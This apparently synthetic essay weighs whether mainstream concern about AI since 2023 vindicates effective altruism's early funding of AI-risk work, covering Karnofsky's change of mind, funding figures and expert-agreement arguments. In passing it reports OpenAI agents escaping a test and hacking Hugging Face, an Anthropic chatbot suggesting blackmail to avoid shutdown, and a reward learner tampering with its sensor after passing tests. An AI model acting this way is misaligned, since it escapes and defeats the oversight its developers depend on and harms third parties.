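# Does mainstream expert concern about AI since 2023 vindicate effective altruism's early focus on it?

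## What effective altruists prioritized, and what it would take to vindicate them

Effective altruism is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. The name came into wide use in 2013, and outsiders knew the movement mainly for its giving to global health. From about 2014, a growing part of it also devoted money and careers to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. At worst, this was an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Few experts or governments took the risk from AI seriously at the time. Since 2023 many have, and some people conclude that this vindicates the effective altruists. Whether it does depends on what they claimed in those earlier years and what they did about it.

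### An older worry

Concern about losing control of advanced AI predates effective altruism. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines than people can would set off runaway growth in intelligence, and he saw that the outcome would depend on whether people could keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (2026), says that Yudkowsky was writing papers by 2008 on how such a machine could destroy all human life. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the case for this concern to a general audience.

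Some of the people who brought this worry into effective altruism took it up before they were effective altruists. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, met several of them that year. He later called them "pre-effective-altruists" because altruism was not clearly their main concern; the blogs he associated with them were mostly about how to reason well. Dylan Matthews recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that the people he met in the movement in 2015 disagreed about how dangerous AI was and how high it should rank, and that two who became prominent in the field had not yet moved to it full-time. So the credit for having the idea first belongs mostly to Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The movement can claim credit for listening to Yudkowsky and Bostrom when most institutions did not, and then funding the work.

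### Karnofsky's refusal and his change of mind

Effective altruists did not immediately accept the case for focusing on AI. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky (2012) responded with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long review in which he declined to recommend it.

He described the institute's argument that within 20 to 100 years someone may build a machine vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The machine would try to maximize a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and nobody would be able to stop it. Human values are a tiny subset of the things such a function could reward, so unless the builders took great care, the machine would in effect wipe out humanity. The institute's proposed solution was a theory of "Friendliness" that would let builders get the function right.

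Karnofsky thought the remedy would fail even on these premises. He put the probability of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on such a machine, even after a hundred brilliant people had checked the argument that its goals were friendly, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, a "tool" that calculates which action would maximize some quantity and reports the answer instead of carrying it out, as an "agent" would. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. Nearly all software ran as a tool, and he saw no reason why very intelligent software should be different. The scenario also seemed to need a sudden jump to general intelligence, which he found unlikely and nobody had publicly argued for.

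He also criticized the organization itself, partly for its "lack of impressive endorsements". He reasoned that if the institute had argued such enormous claims well, it ought to have won better support. He was counting expert silence in 2012 as evidence against the worry, much as expert alarm is now supposed to be evidence for it. He still rated the reduction of extinction risks a relatively high-potential area for philanthropy, and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for better organizations.

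Karnofsky's fullest account of what changed his mind is a personal document from 2016, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and came to suspect that their colleagues had no hidden counterarguments and were either uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. He expected the field to ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, but public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning a machine's values with human ones was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher defend his own distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he had therefore misread academics' silence. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016)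 described his shift from skeptic to advocate and credited the movement with being early to an important issue.

Karnofsky's conclusion is awkward for anyone who now cites experts in the movement's favor. If AI researchers had no special authority on this question in 2012, it is unclear why their alarm should carry weight in 2023. A fair answer is that, on Karnofsky's account, their silence meant little because most of them had not examined the question. The worry of a researcher who has since examined it is better evidence than the silence of one who never did. But this answer covers only experts who did examine the question, and it is weaker for those who took their worry from the movement's own writings.

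### The size of the bet

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority. Around the same time, 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, began encouraging graduates to work on the problem.

The field they entered was tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organizations working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at Yudkowsky's institute and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These figures are rough, since companies' share is based on a loosely guessed $300,000 per researcher and the totals leave out ordinary computer science that might turn out to be relevant.

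Effective altruists gave far more to global health than to AI risk. A rough breakdown of the movement's 2019 giving shows about $185 million for global health and $40 million for AI risk, out of some $416 million; farm animals also received more than AI did. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public grant records, lists $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it (some $1.6 billion) for global health. Open Philanthropy pledged $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2021, up from $100 million the year before, according to an announcement quoted under *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*. Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, found that global health was Open Philanthropy's largest area of spending in most years, and that catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, usually came second from 2017.

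Between 2014 and 2022, effective altruists ranked AI among their top causes but spent only a modest share of their money on it, though the sums were very large for the field. Money was also only part of what they committed. When Karnofsky announced the 2016 decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he described it as a bigger bet than Open Philanthropy was placing on any other cause that year, in senior staff time though not necessarily in funds. People who chose careers in AI safety bet more than that, and grants databases don't record their commitment.

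### Importance, neglectedness, tractability

Effective altruists compare causes by three tests. Importance is how large the problem is, neglectedness how little others spend on it, and tractability how far extra effort would reduce it. They often write the tests as factors of a single product:

$$
\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}
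$$

The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate terms cancel, so the formula is true by definition, but it shows what a person must estimate. Based on the spending figures above, an extra million dollars would have enlarged the field by 57% in 2014 but by only 15% in 2016. A cause can therefore become much less neglected in two years without becoming less important. In his 2016 personal document, Karnofsky recalled wondering in 2015 whether the attention that had convinced him had also convinced others, so that the cause had stopped being promising just as he came round to it.

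He decided that it had not. He considered the cause important because he saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He considered it neglected because he found only a few organizations working on the risks, most of them tied to the movement, and knew of no large private funder except Elon Musk. Tractability had always been his biggest doubt, since the technology might be more than a century away and early work might be useless. He grew less doubtful because researchers could already state some of the technical problems. For instance, a reinforcement learning system learns to maximize a reward signal, and a sufficiently capable one might learn to tamper with the sensor that delivers the reward, and might do so only after it had passed every test. Even so, he called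 the cause's tractability only "reasonable", and rested part of his case on the hope that a larger field would be useful later even if the early research was not.

### Four claims, and what has changed

A person who says that effective altruists were right about AI may mean any of the following.

- The capability claim: AI would become very powerful within decades.
- The danger claim: such AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
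- The priority claim: an extra unit of money or work did more good on AI risk than on other causes.
- The impact claim: what the movement did about AI made things better than they would otherwise have been.

Suppose a villager warns that a company will build a dam upstream and that it may burst, and she argues that the village should spend its next pound on preventing this rather than on the clinic. The company builds the dam, and cracks appear. She was right that the dam would be built and that it would be dangerous. But if the company's engineers were going to repair the cracks anyway, or if nothing the village could afford would have helped, she was wrong about how to spend the money. Whether her campaign made the valley safer is a separate question. It may have done some good, even if the clinic would have done more with the money, or it may have led the company to rush a bad repair.

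The danger claim also covers a wide range of views. The Singularity Institute held that catastrophe was the default outcome. Karnofsky's rough impression in 2016 was that a catastrophic accident was not highly likely overall, since people would take precautions, but that the stakes could still make the risk very important. An expert who now calls the risk serious agrees with both, so that judgment does not show which was right.

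The danger claim gained standing in 2023, when leading researchers and the heads of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk and governments took up the subject. In 2026 attention moved to how AI systems themselves behave. Goedecke wrote that September that the behavior of AI agents does seem to confirm many of the early worries, though he still finds the extinction scenario "too silly to credit". None of this bears directly on the priority claim, which also depends on the year in question. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, observed that AI safety now has its own institutions and momentum, and argued that a newcomer would generally do more good in neglected areas alongside it. That view is consistent with AI safety having been the best use of an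 extra dollar in 2016.

### A sound decision and a good outcome

Whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time is a different question from whether it turned out well. Karnofsky applied this distinction to himself. He thought his 2012 views were wrong but not "mistaken", a word he reserved for views that he should have, and easily could have, changed sooner, or that he had held on to out of stubbornness or bad logic. He attributed his change of mind mostly to new observations.

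The 2016 decision should be examined the same way. Before announcing it, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, favoring likely critics, and 25 agreed. Karnofsky reported that he found fewer strong skeptics than he had expected and that those who had a view generally supported the plan. He also reported that most of the researchers had spent little time on the question and that a few prominent people, possibly the harshest critics, had declined to talk. He listed among his reservations the risk that his advisers and the movement formed an "echo chamber". This was a respectable amount of checking for a speculative grant program, but it gave little support for any confident belief about the danger from AI.

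Later expert concern can only partly improve this picture. If researchers became worried because they finally weighed arguments that were available in 2016, their concern suggests that those arguments were good and that effective altruists had judged them well. If they became worried because of systems built after 2016, their earlier doubt and later worry may both have been reasonable, and the movement may have been lucky.

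The movement also made many bets, which weakens a single success as evidence of good judgment. Karnofsky's approach was "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Suppose two funders each back ten unrelated long shots, and each bet has a 10% chance of success for the better funder and a 5% chance for the worse one. The better funder has a 65% chance of at least one hit, and the worse one has a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio in favor of good judgment is therefore only about 1.6, meaning that at least one hit is about 1.6 times as probable for the better funder as for the worse one. The real case is somewhat stronger because Open Philanthropy named AI in advance as its largest bet of 2016, so nobody had to pick it out of the list afterwards.

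## The case that the early focus was prescient

The journalist Dylan Matthews publicly criticized effective altruists' interest in AI in 2015 and publicly retracted the criticism in 2026. His retraction is a good source for the strongest version of the claim that effective altruists showed foresight, because he explains which of his reasons for doubt turned out to be wrong.

### The quarrel of 2015

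In the summer of 2015, Matthews attended EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He had associated the movement with buying malaria nets and pressing companies to stop caging hens, but most of the attendees he met wanted to talk about AI, and several told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. In his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he praised the movement's work on poverty and factory farming but worried that speculation about AI was drawing it away from the poor. He also suspected self-interest, because tech workers dominated the movement and, in his view, the computer science majors among them had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

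That phrase came from a calculation. Matthews quoted Bostrom's estimate that $10^{52}$ people, each living for 100 years, could one day exist if humanity learned to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. With so many lives at stake, even a minute reduction in the chance of extinction would outweigh anything a charity could do for people alive today. Suppose, Matthews wrote, that giving $1,000 to MIRI lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by $10^{-17}$. The expected number of lives saved is then

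$$
10^{52} \times 10^{-17} = 10^{35}.
$$

But the donation may lower the probability by only $10^{-66}$, in which case it saves a minuscule fraction of one life. Matthews doubted that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell these cases apart. He added that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything", in a passage that *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) later reprinted.

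The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He agreed that arguments from minuscule probabilities are shaky, but said that people worried about AI rarely used them. He objected to the figure of $10^{-66}$. To show how small it is, he invented a story in which a tornado carries off a researcher just as he is about to switch on a hostile superintelligence. A meteorite hits the man in mid-air, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper reports that Trump and Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied the probabilities and got $10^{-65}$, so anyone who assigns $10^{-66}$ to a donation to MIRI working thinks that is ten times less likely than this story. He thought Matthews had started from a feeling that such charities were no good and added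 zeroes until the calculation supported it.

Alexander was right about that number, but his reply gives less support to AI charities than it seems to. A donation could also have had no effect on the risk, or made it worse, and the tornado example doesn't rule that out. His practical conclusion was modest too. He gave less than a third of his own donations to charities working on existential risk, admitted that he could not justify the split, and respected people who gave less. He wanted effective altruists to let people who worried about AI into the movement and treat them with respect. Matthews has since come to agree with him on the narrower point that AI deserved a hearing.

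### The retraction and the argument from silence

In April 2026 Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". By then he had left journalism and worked for Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder of AI risk work. His employer has a stake in this conclusion, so his change of mind is itself weaker evidence than a disinterested critic's would be, though readers can still check his reasoning for themselves.

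Matthews says he was skeptical largely because only a small community seemed to take the danger seriously. He had thought that if it were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. (Karnofsky had reasoned similarly in 2012.) Matthews now believes that these institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in trying.

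1. In 2015 a main reason to doubt that AI was a serious danger was that mainstream institutions were silent about it.
2. Their silence was evidence against the danger only if they would probably have spoken up had the danger been real.
3. Since 2023 many of them have spoken up, and AI systems that most computer scientists did not foresee now exist.
4. So the silence has ended, and it was a poor reason for doubt even in 2015, because the institutions had not been looking.
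5. People who discounted the silence in 2015 therefore judged better than people who relied on it.

Matthews's argument depends only on the claim that institutional silence was a bad guide. This makes it better than the argument that "experts now agree, so it is true", which requires experts to agree and to have authority about the future of AI. They do not agree, and Karnofsky concluded that no academic field has that authority. Matthews can support his claim with the success of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, which far exceeded what most computer scientists expected. If they were calm because they thought powerful AI was remote, their calm was not a judgment about whether it would be dangerous. That remains so even if some of today's worried experts are exaggerating.

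As a made-up example, suppose that a person in 2015 puts the chance of serious danger from AI at 10% before taking institutions' silence into account, and that institutions would have a 90% chance of staying silent if there were no danger. If institutions are attentive, and would have only a 30% chance of staying silent about a real danger, their silence should lower the person's estimate to just under 4%. If they are inattentive, and would have an 85% chance of staying silent about a real danger, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. Learning that the institutions were inattentive therefore restores almost all of the original 10%, but it cannot raise the estimate above that. A higher estimate would require evidence about AI itself, or some reason to think that the experts who now worry have found such evidence.

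### Was the silence inattention?

The argument depends on people having kept silent because they overlooked the danger, not because they had considered and rejected the case for it. Some of them have explained why they kept silent. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, from August 2026, a journalist recalls meeting Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that May. Soares was baffled that so few reporters covered the danger. The journalist kept thinking about the conversation but wrote nothing, because the subject seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst, and took it up only after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. The journalist never describes examining the case for danger and rejecting it.

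The career of Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, also supports this case. According to a Washington Post report that appeared in Spanish as La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), he told an audience in Berkeley in 2022 that an AI that believed it could kill us would probably do so. He was three years out of university and working at an obscure nonprofit, and few people noticed. In September 2026, as a team leader at the frontier lab Anthropic, he posted that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%. Tens of millions of people saw the post, and state and federal lawmakers repeated his concern. His message had hardly changed, so people can't have ignored it earlier because of a flaw that he later fixed.

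The silence in 2015 was also only partial. The mainstream AI researcher Stuart Russell sat on the main panel at the conference Matthews attended. That same month, Karnofsky's organization published a review noting that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on the risks of AI. The institute had already held a conference on the subject and issued an open letter and a list of research priorities. This makes the first step less accurate as history, but it hurts the skeptics more than it hurts Matthews's argument, because anyone relying on the silence in August 2015 was overlooking people who had already spoken up.

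The silence has clearly ended since then. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published two months later in the left-wing magazine The Nation, faulted progressive critics of AI for dismissing such warnings as marketing. The same article notes that the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru still reject much of the talk of danger, so there are many public warnings but no consensus.

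Another doubt is whether people began to speak up for good reasons. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher formerly at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the events of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, dried the ground out. But he also observes that fear sells, and that some of the most extreme views of the risk were the ones that reached the public. If frightening claims spread because they are frightening, their spread is weak evidence that they are true. This matters less for Matthews's argument than for an appeal to popular or expert opinion, because he can point to the AI systems themselves as proof that the institutions failed to look ahead. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate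 Plot*, rejects the suggestion that companies invented the danger to sell their products. He points out that the company leaders who now give these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies.

### What Matthews gives the early worriers credit for

Matthews praises openness to the idea that AI might soon improve a great deal and upend social and economic life, and the willingness of particular people to stake their careers on that idea. He remembers talking in 2015 to Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, among others. Olah more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, and later co-founded Anthropic. Askell shapes the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a group that does technical safety work outside the big labs.

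He does not credit them with forecasting the danger exactly or ranking AI correctly among other causes. That would be hard to do, since they disagreed with one another about both and still do. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). If events support the more pessimistic people in his circle, that would count against his earlier view.

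Matthews now tries to take startling predictions about AI seriously even when he doubts them. He borrows an example about the historian Edward Keenan, who held that the great rupture in twentieth-century Russia was the collectivization of farming from 1928, and that the Bolshevik Revolution was a blip. Other historians could call this view crazy, but nobody would have called Keenan a fool. Similarly, Matthews still finds 30% annual economic growth unlikely, but he will listen to someone who argues for it.

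Two things make these people's success weaker evidence of good judgment. First, Matthews admits that he does not remember everyone he met at the conference, and he is more likely to remember those who became famous. His story leaves out attendees who staked their careers on AI and achieved little. Second, openness to strange futures has a mixed record. Matthews himself cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as an example of speculation going badly wrong. Someone who took every such group seriously would have been right about AI but wrong about much else. Effective altruists deserve credit for foresight to the extent that they could tell in advance that AI was the better bet. Karnofsky at least tried to find out by talking to AI researchers.

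### From foresight about technology to the four claims

This evidence best supports the claim about AI's capabilities. Lambert told the Post that he had not taken Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seriously when Amodei predicted that AI would take over software engineering. AI now writes Lambert's code for him, and he credits AI safety advocates with remarkable foresight. But in La Nación's account of the same interview, he also suggested that ten years of being right can give people a god complex, and warned that success in predicting recent trends does not mean that more speculative predictions will come true.

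Lambert's warning applies to the danger claim. People who predict that AI will write software find out within a few years whether they were right, and they can correct their methods. Nobody has had such practice at predicting whether machines will permanently escape human control. A Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, similarly says that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge" of what machines that don't yet exist will become. Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher, asks where Hubinger's 10% comes from, much as Matthews asked about made-up probabilities in 2015. The argument from silence removes one important reason for dismissing the danger, but it doesn't answer Hooker because it doesn't show how large the danger is.

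Expert concern since 2023 does even less to support the claim that AI deserved priority. The calculation that Matthews and Alexander disputed depended on how far $1,000 would reduce the risk, and a person can come to think the risk is 10% without learning anything about that. Alexander had treated the value of working on the problem as a separate question in another 2015 essay, which *SSC discussion No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work* summarizes. He argued that people would eventually build human-level AI, that progress would carry it far beyond that level, and that our existence would then depend on whether its goals matched ours. His case also required that useful work on the problem be possible, and the fact that experts now voice concern is no evidence of that. Some critics at the time also objected more to ranking AI above other causes than to the claim that it was dangerous.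 Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, mocked worry about superintelligent machines as "the smart person's Kool Aid", yet he accepted that such machines might be dangerous and complained that other risks were more pressing and more probable. Today's concern may show that he underestimated the probability, but he could still be right that money would have done more good elsewhere.

Matthews calls the work of the people he met "incredibly impactful", but his examples mostly show influence. Olah helped found Anthropic, one of the most powerful AI companies in the world. Whether that made things better depends on whether Anthropic has made AI safer or has mainly sped up its development.

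## The objection that the movement helped produce the concern

Effective altruists spent years, and hundreds of millions of dollars, trying to end the silence that Matthews relied on in 2015. This is awkward for anyone who now cites expert concern in the movement's favor, because a group that pays to spread a belief can't simply count its spread as confirmation. The problem applies to the worry of people outside the movement, such as university researchers, legislators and journalists, since effective altruists' own worry was never supposed to count as confirmation.

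Critics make a strong and a weak version of this objection. The strong version is that members of the movement orchestrated the concern, planning who would say what and when. The weak version, which requires no conspiracy, is that donors openly paid for the research, fellowships and media that made worry about AI respectable, so the spread of that worry is poor evidence that it is justified.

### The charge of orchestration

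David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made an early version of the strong charge in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a $1 billion plot by billionaires in the movement. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a similar charge in an essay in The Free Press in September 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, an unrelated Indian newspaper, Sankar called effective altruism the ideological force behind AI safety and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He compared them to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who promised to spend his fortune protecting humanity but stole billions from his customers. Bankman-Fried's case shows that a person can use the movement's language to cover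 self-interest, but it isn't evidence that anyone else has done so. Sankar also has an interest in the dispute, because his company sells AI software.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published a much more detailed case in October 2026. Its reporters alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. They found somebody with ties to effective altruism at nearly every step in a series of events that began with the attack on Hugging Face in July. Within days of the attack, two congressmen introduced AI bills, and by the end of the month frontier lab employees had signed the open letter on pacing AI development. In August two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation of the attack. In September Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic. Days later Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development,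 and the heads of three rival companies endorsed his call.

Some of these links do show coordination. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the open letter "organizational support". Coxon announced his resignation on X from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes earlier, and three people, including Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently given the newspaper his story in advance, and he had probably told a few allies when he would post. But campaigners and companies routinely make announcements this way. The timing shows that Coxon planned his own publicity, which is far less than planning the whole summer's events.

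Most of the other links show only that people knew each other. METR's founder has had an account on the movement's online forum since 2014. Redwood's founder once dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over the collapse of FTX. One author of the August investigation is married to the founder of the research center where METR began. The field was tiny and a few donors paid for most of it, so reporters would be about as likely to find ties like these whether or not anyone had a plan, which makes the ties almost no evidence of one. By the same standard, the newspaper itself would belong to the network. Peter Thiel co-founded it as a student, and *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's donors, names him as an early lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

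The links between money and people are no stronger. Guidelight's Page Hedley was a director at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The reporters note that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but that fund closed in 2022, before Hedley became a director. Anthropic is among the larger campaign contributors to both congressmen, but this shows only that a company with a stake in regulation gives money to lawmakers who work on it. One of their two bills was an amended version of an earlier bill, so its sponsor did not need the attack to become interested.

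At least one link is wrong, and another is unsupported. According to The Stanford Review, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded and now leads the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode. Tallinn was one of several founders. Campos and Schiff name another, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who was the institute's president for most of its history. The reporters also call Jason Crawford a "fellow effective altruist", without giving evidence, to connect Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to the movement through Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute. Crawford is known for advocating faster technological progress, so his institute would be an unlikely place to recruit people for a slowdown. Without Crawford, their case against Adler consists only of a donation to a political committee that Anthropic also supports.

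Even if every link were sound, the charge would not explain the main events. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, and the reporters call the attack a "standalone cybersecurity incident" that effective altruists exploited. People can be ready to exploit an accident without having planned the response to it. The reporters also don't say how the network got the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind to endorse a slowdown that could cost their companies money. And the alleged plot covers about eight weeks in 2026, while leading researchers had been publicly voicing alarm since 2023.

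### What the donors paid for

The evidence for the weak version is much better, partly because the donors said what they were doing. The Washington Post described their strategy in a report that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). According to the report, Open Philanthropy set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join leading companies and press for change from inside. It spent nearly half a billion dollars on this, through think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes, research grants and scholarships. Campos and Schiff put its grants for the whole field at $330 million by 2023, so the newspaper probably counted more broadly. Either sum was very large for a field that had been small a few years earlier.

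Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a scholar of nuclear war and climate change, to start a research initiative on existential risk at Stanford University. The funder's fellowship for student leaders at various universities paid up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and as much as $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Gabriel Mukobi, who started Stanford's student group on AI alignment, wrote that the group would "funnel" promising recruits toward the field and, to protect its reputation, "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Students recruited this way were less likely to meet the people best placed to find fault with the argument about AI risk, which weakens the case for counting those recruits as evidence.

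Edwards similarly noticed that writers in the field posted their work on shared forums and revised it in response to comments, a kind of peer review that didn't involve outside experts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* likewise describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies technology and society, and several colleagues analyzed four of this culture's practices: online communities and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that overlapping groups had merged into a single "epistemic community", a set of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The members' moral convictions and factual claims reinforce each other,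 and because members work throughout industry, universities and policy organizations, their ideas keep entering public debate. Ahmed and her colleagues also noted that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had paid in 2022 for organizations and media projects that spread these ideas.

Ahmed gave a more specific example to Hendrix (2024) in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. By Ahmed's account, some computer science professors took Future Fund money to get out of a semester's teaching, and saw it as an ordinary grant without asking what ideological project lay behind it. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a professor who doesn't know what a donor believes can hardly shape findings to please that donor. But the professor's research still makes the field look larger and more respectable, and outsiders may mistake the field's size for the strength of its case.

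Ahmed's study has an insularity problem too. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and one of the issue's editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. That doesn't make the study's description wrong, but it does show how easily people who share any outlook end up checking each other's work.

Since then donors have begun paying to reach the general public. The Washington Post reported in April 2026, in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make videos and other material about AI safety. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views, while one collaboration with a paid YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Another YouTuber said few people watched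 his video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

The donors' influence on public opinion has limits, though. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a group of marketing specialists now working on AI safety found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, after jobs and human relationships. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, still leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

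### When agreement counts as evidence

A person with no special knowledge of AI might reasonably want to count the experts on each side. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman explained that counting them is a mistake when some experts just adopt another's opinion. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the question by asking a follower.

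Goldman proved this with a likelihood ratio. Let $H$ be the claim that AI is a serious danger, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' believing it. The evidence from both of them together is

$$
\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)}
= \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)}
\times \frac{P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y \mid X \text{ and not } H)}.
$$

The final fraction is how much $Y$'s belief adds for someone who already knows that $X$ believes the claim. If $Y$ always copies $X$, the fraction is 1 divided by 1, and $Y$ adds nothing. The same is true if $Y$ copies $X$ 80% of the time, whether $X$ is right or wrong. $Y$ adds evidence only if $Y$ is more likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is right than when $X$ is wrong.

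This can happen in two ways. $Y$ may reach the conclusion without relying on $X$, for example by running a separate experiment. Or $Y$ may hear $X$'s reasons, look for flaws that $X$ never considered, and agree only after finding the reasons sound. Independence is a matter of degree, so a researcher's concern can still count as further evidence even if it began with reading Bostrom, provided that she would probably have rejected a bad argument.

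Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts with a 1% estimate that the danger is serious. Ten experts then say they are worried, and each is twice as likely to worry if the danger is serious as if it is not. If the experts reached their views independently, the estimate should rise to about 91%. If they all took their view from the same source, so that the ten opinions count as only one, it should rise to about 2%.

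| How the ten came to worry | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each judged independently | 1,024 | 91% |
| Three judged independently and seven echoed them | 8 | 7% |
| One judged and nine echoed that person | 2 | 2% |
| One judged and nine checked the reasoning, each adding a ratio of 1.2 | 10.3 | 9% |
| Each judged independently, but funding lowered each ratio to 1.4 | 29 | 23% |

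In any of these cases, a newspaper could report that ten leading experts were worried. Even if weak checking makes the other nine only slightly more likely to agree when the first expert is right, their agreement raises the estimate from 2% to 9%.

Goldman's principle is that people who merely follow an expert add no evidence for the expert's view. In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady argued that this is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If people who know a field well tend to pick its most reliable experts, an expert's large following is some evidence in her favor, even if none of her followers examined the question. An AI researcher's agreement might therefore add some evidence if she defers to a worried colleague because she knows the quality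 of his work, but agreement adds less among people brought together by a donor-funded fellowship or reading group.

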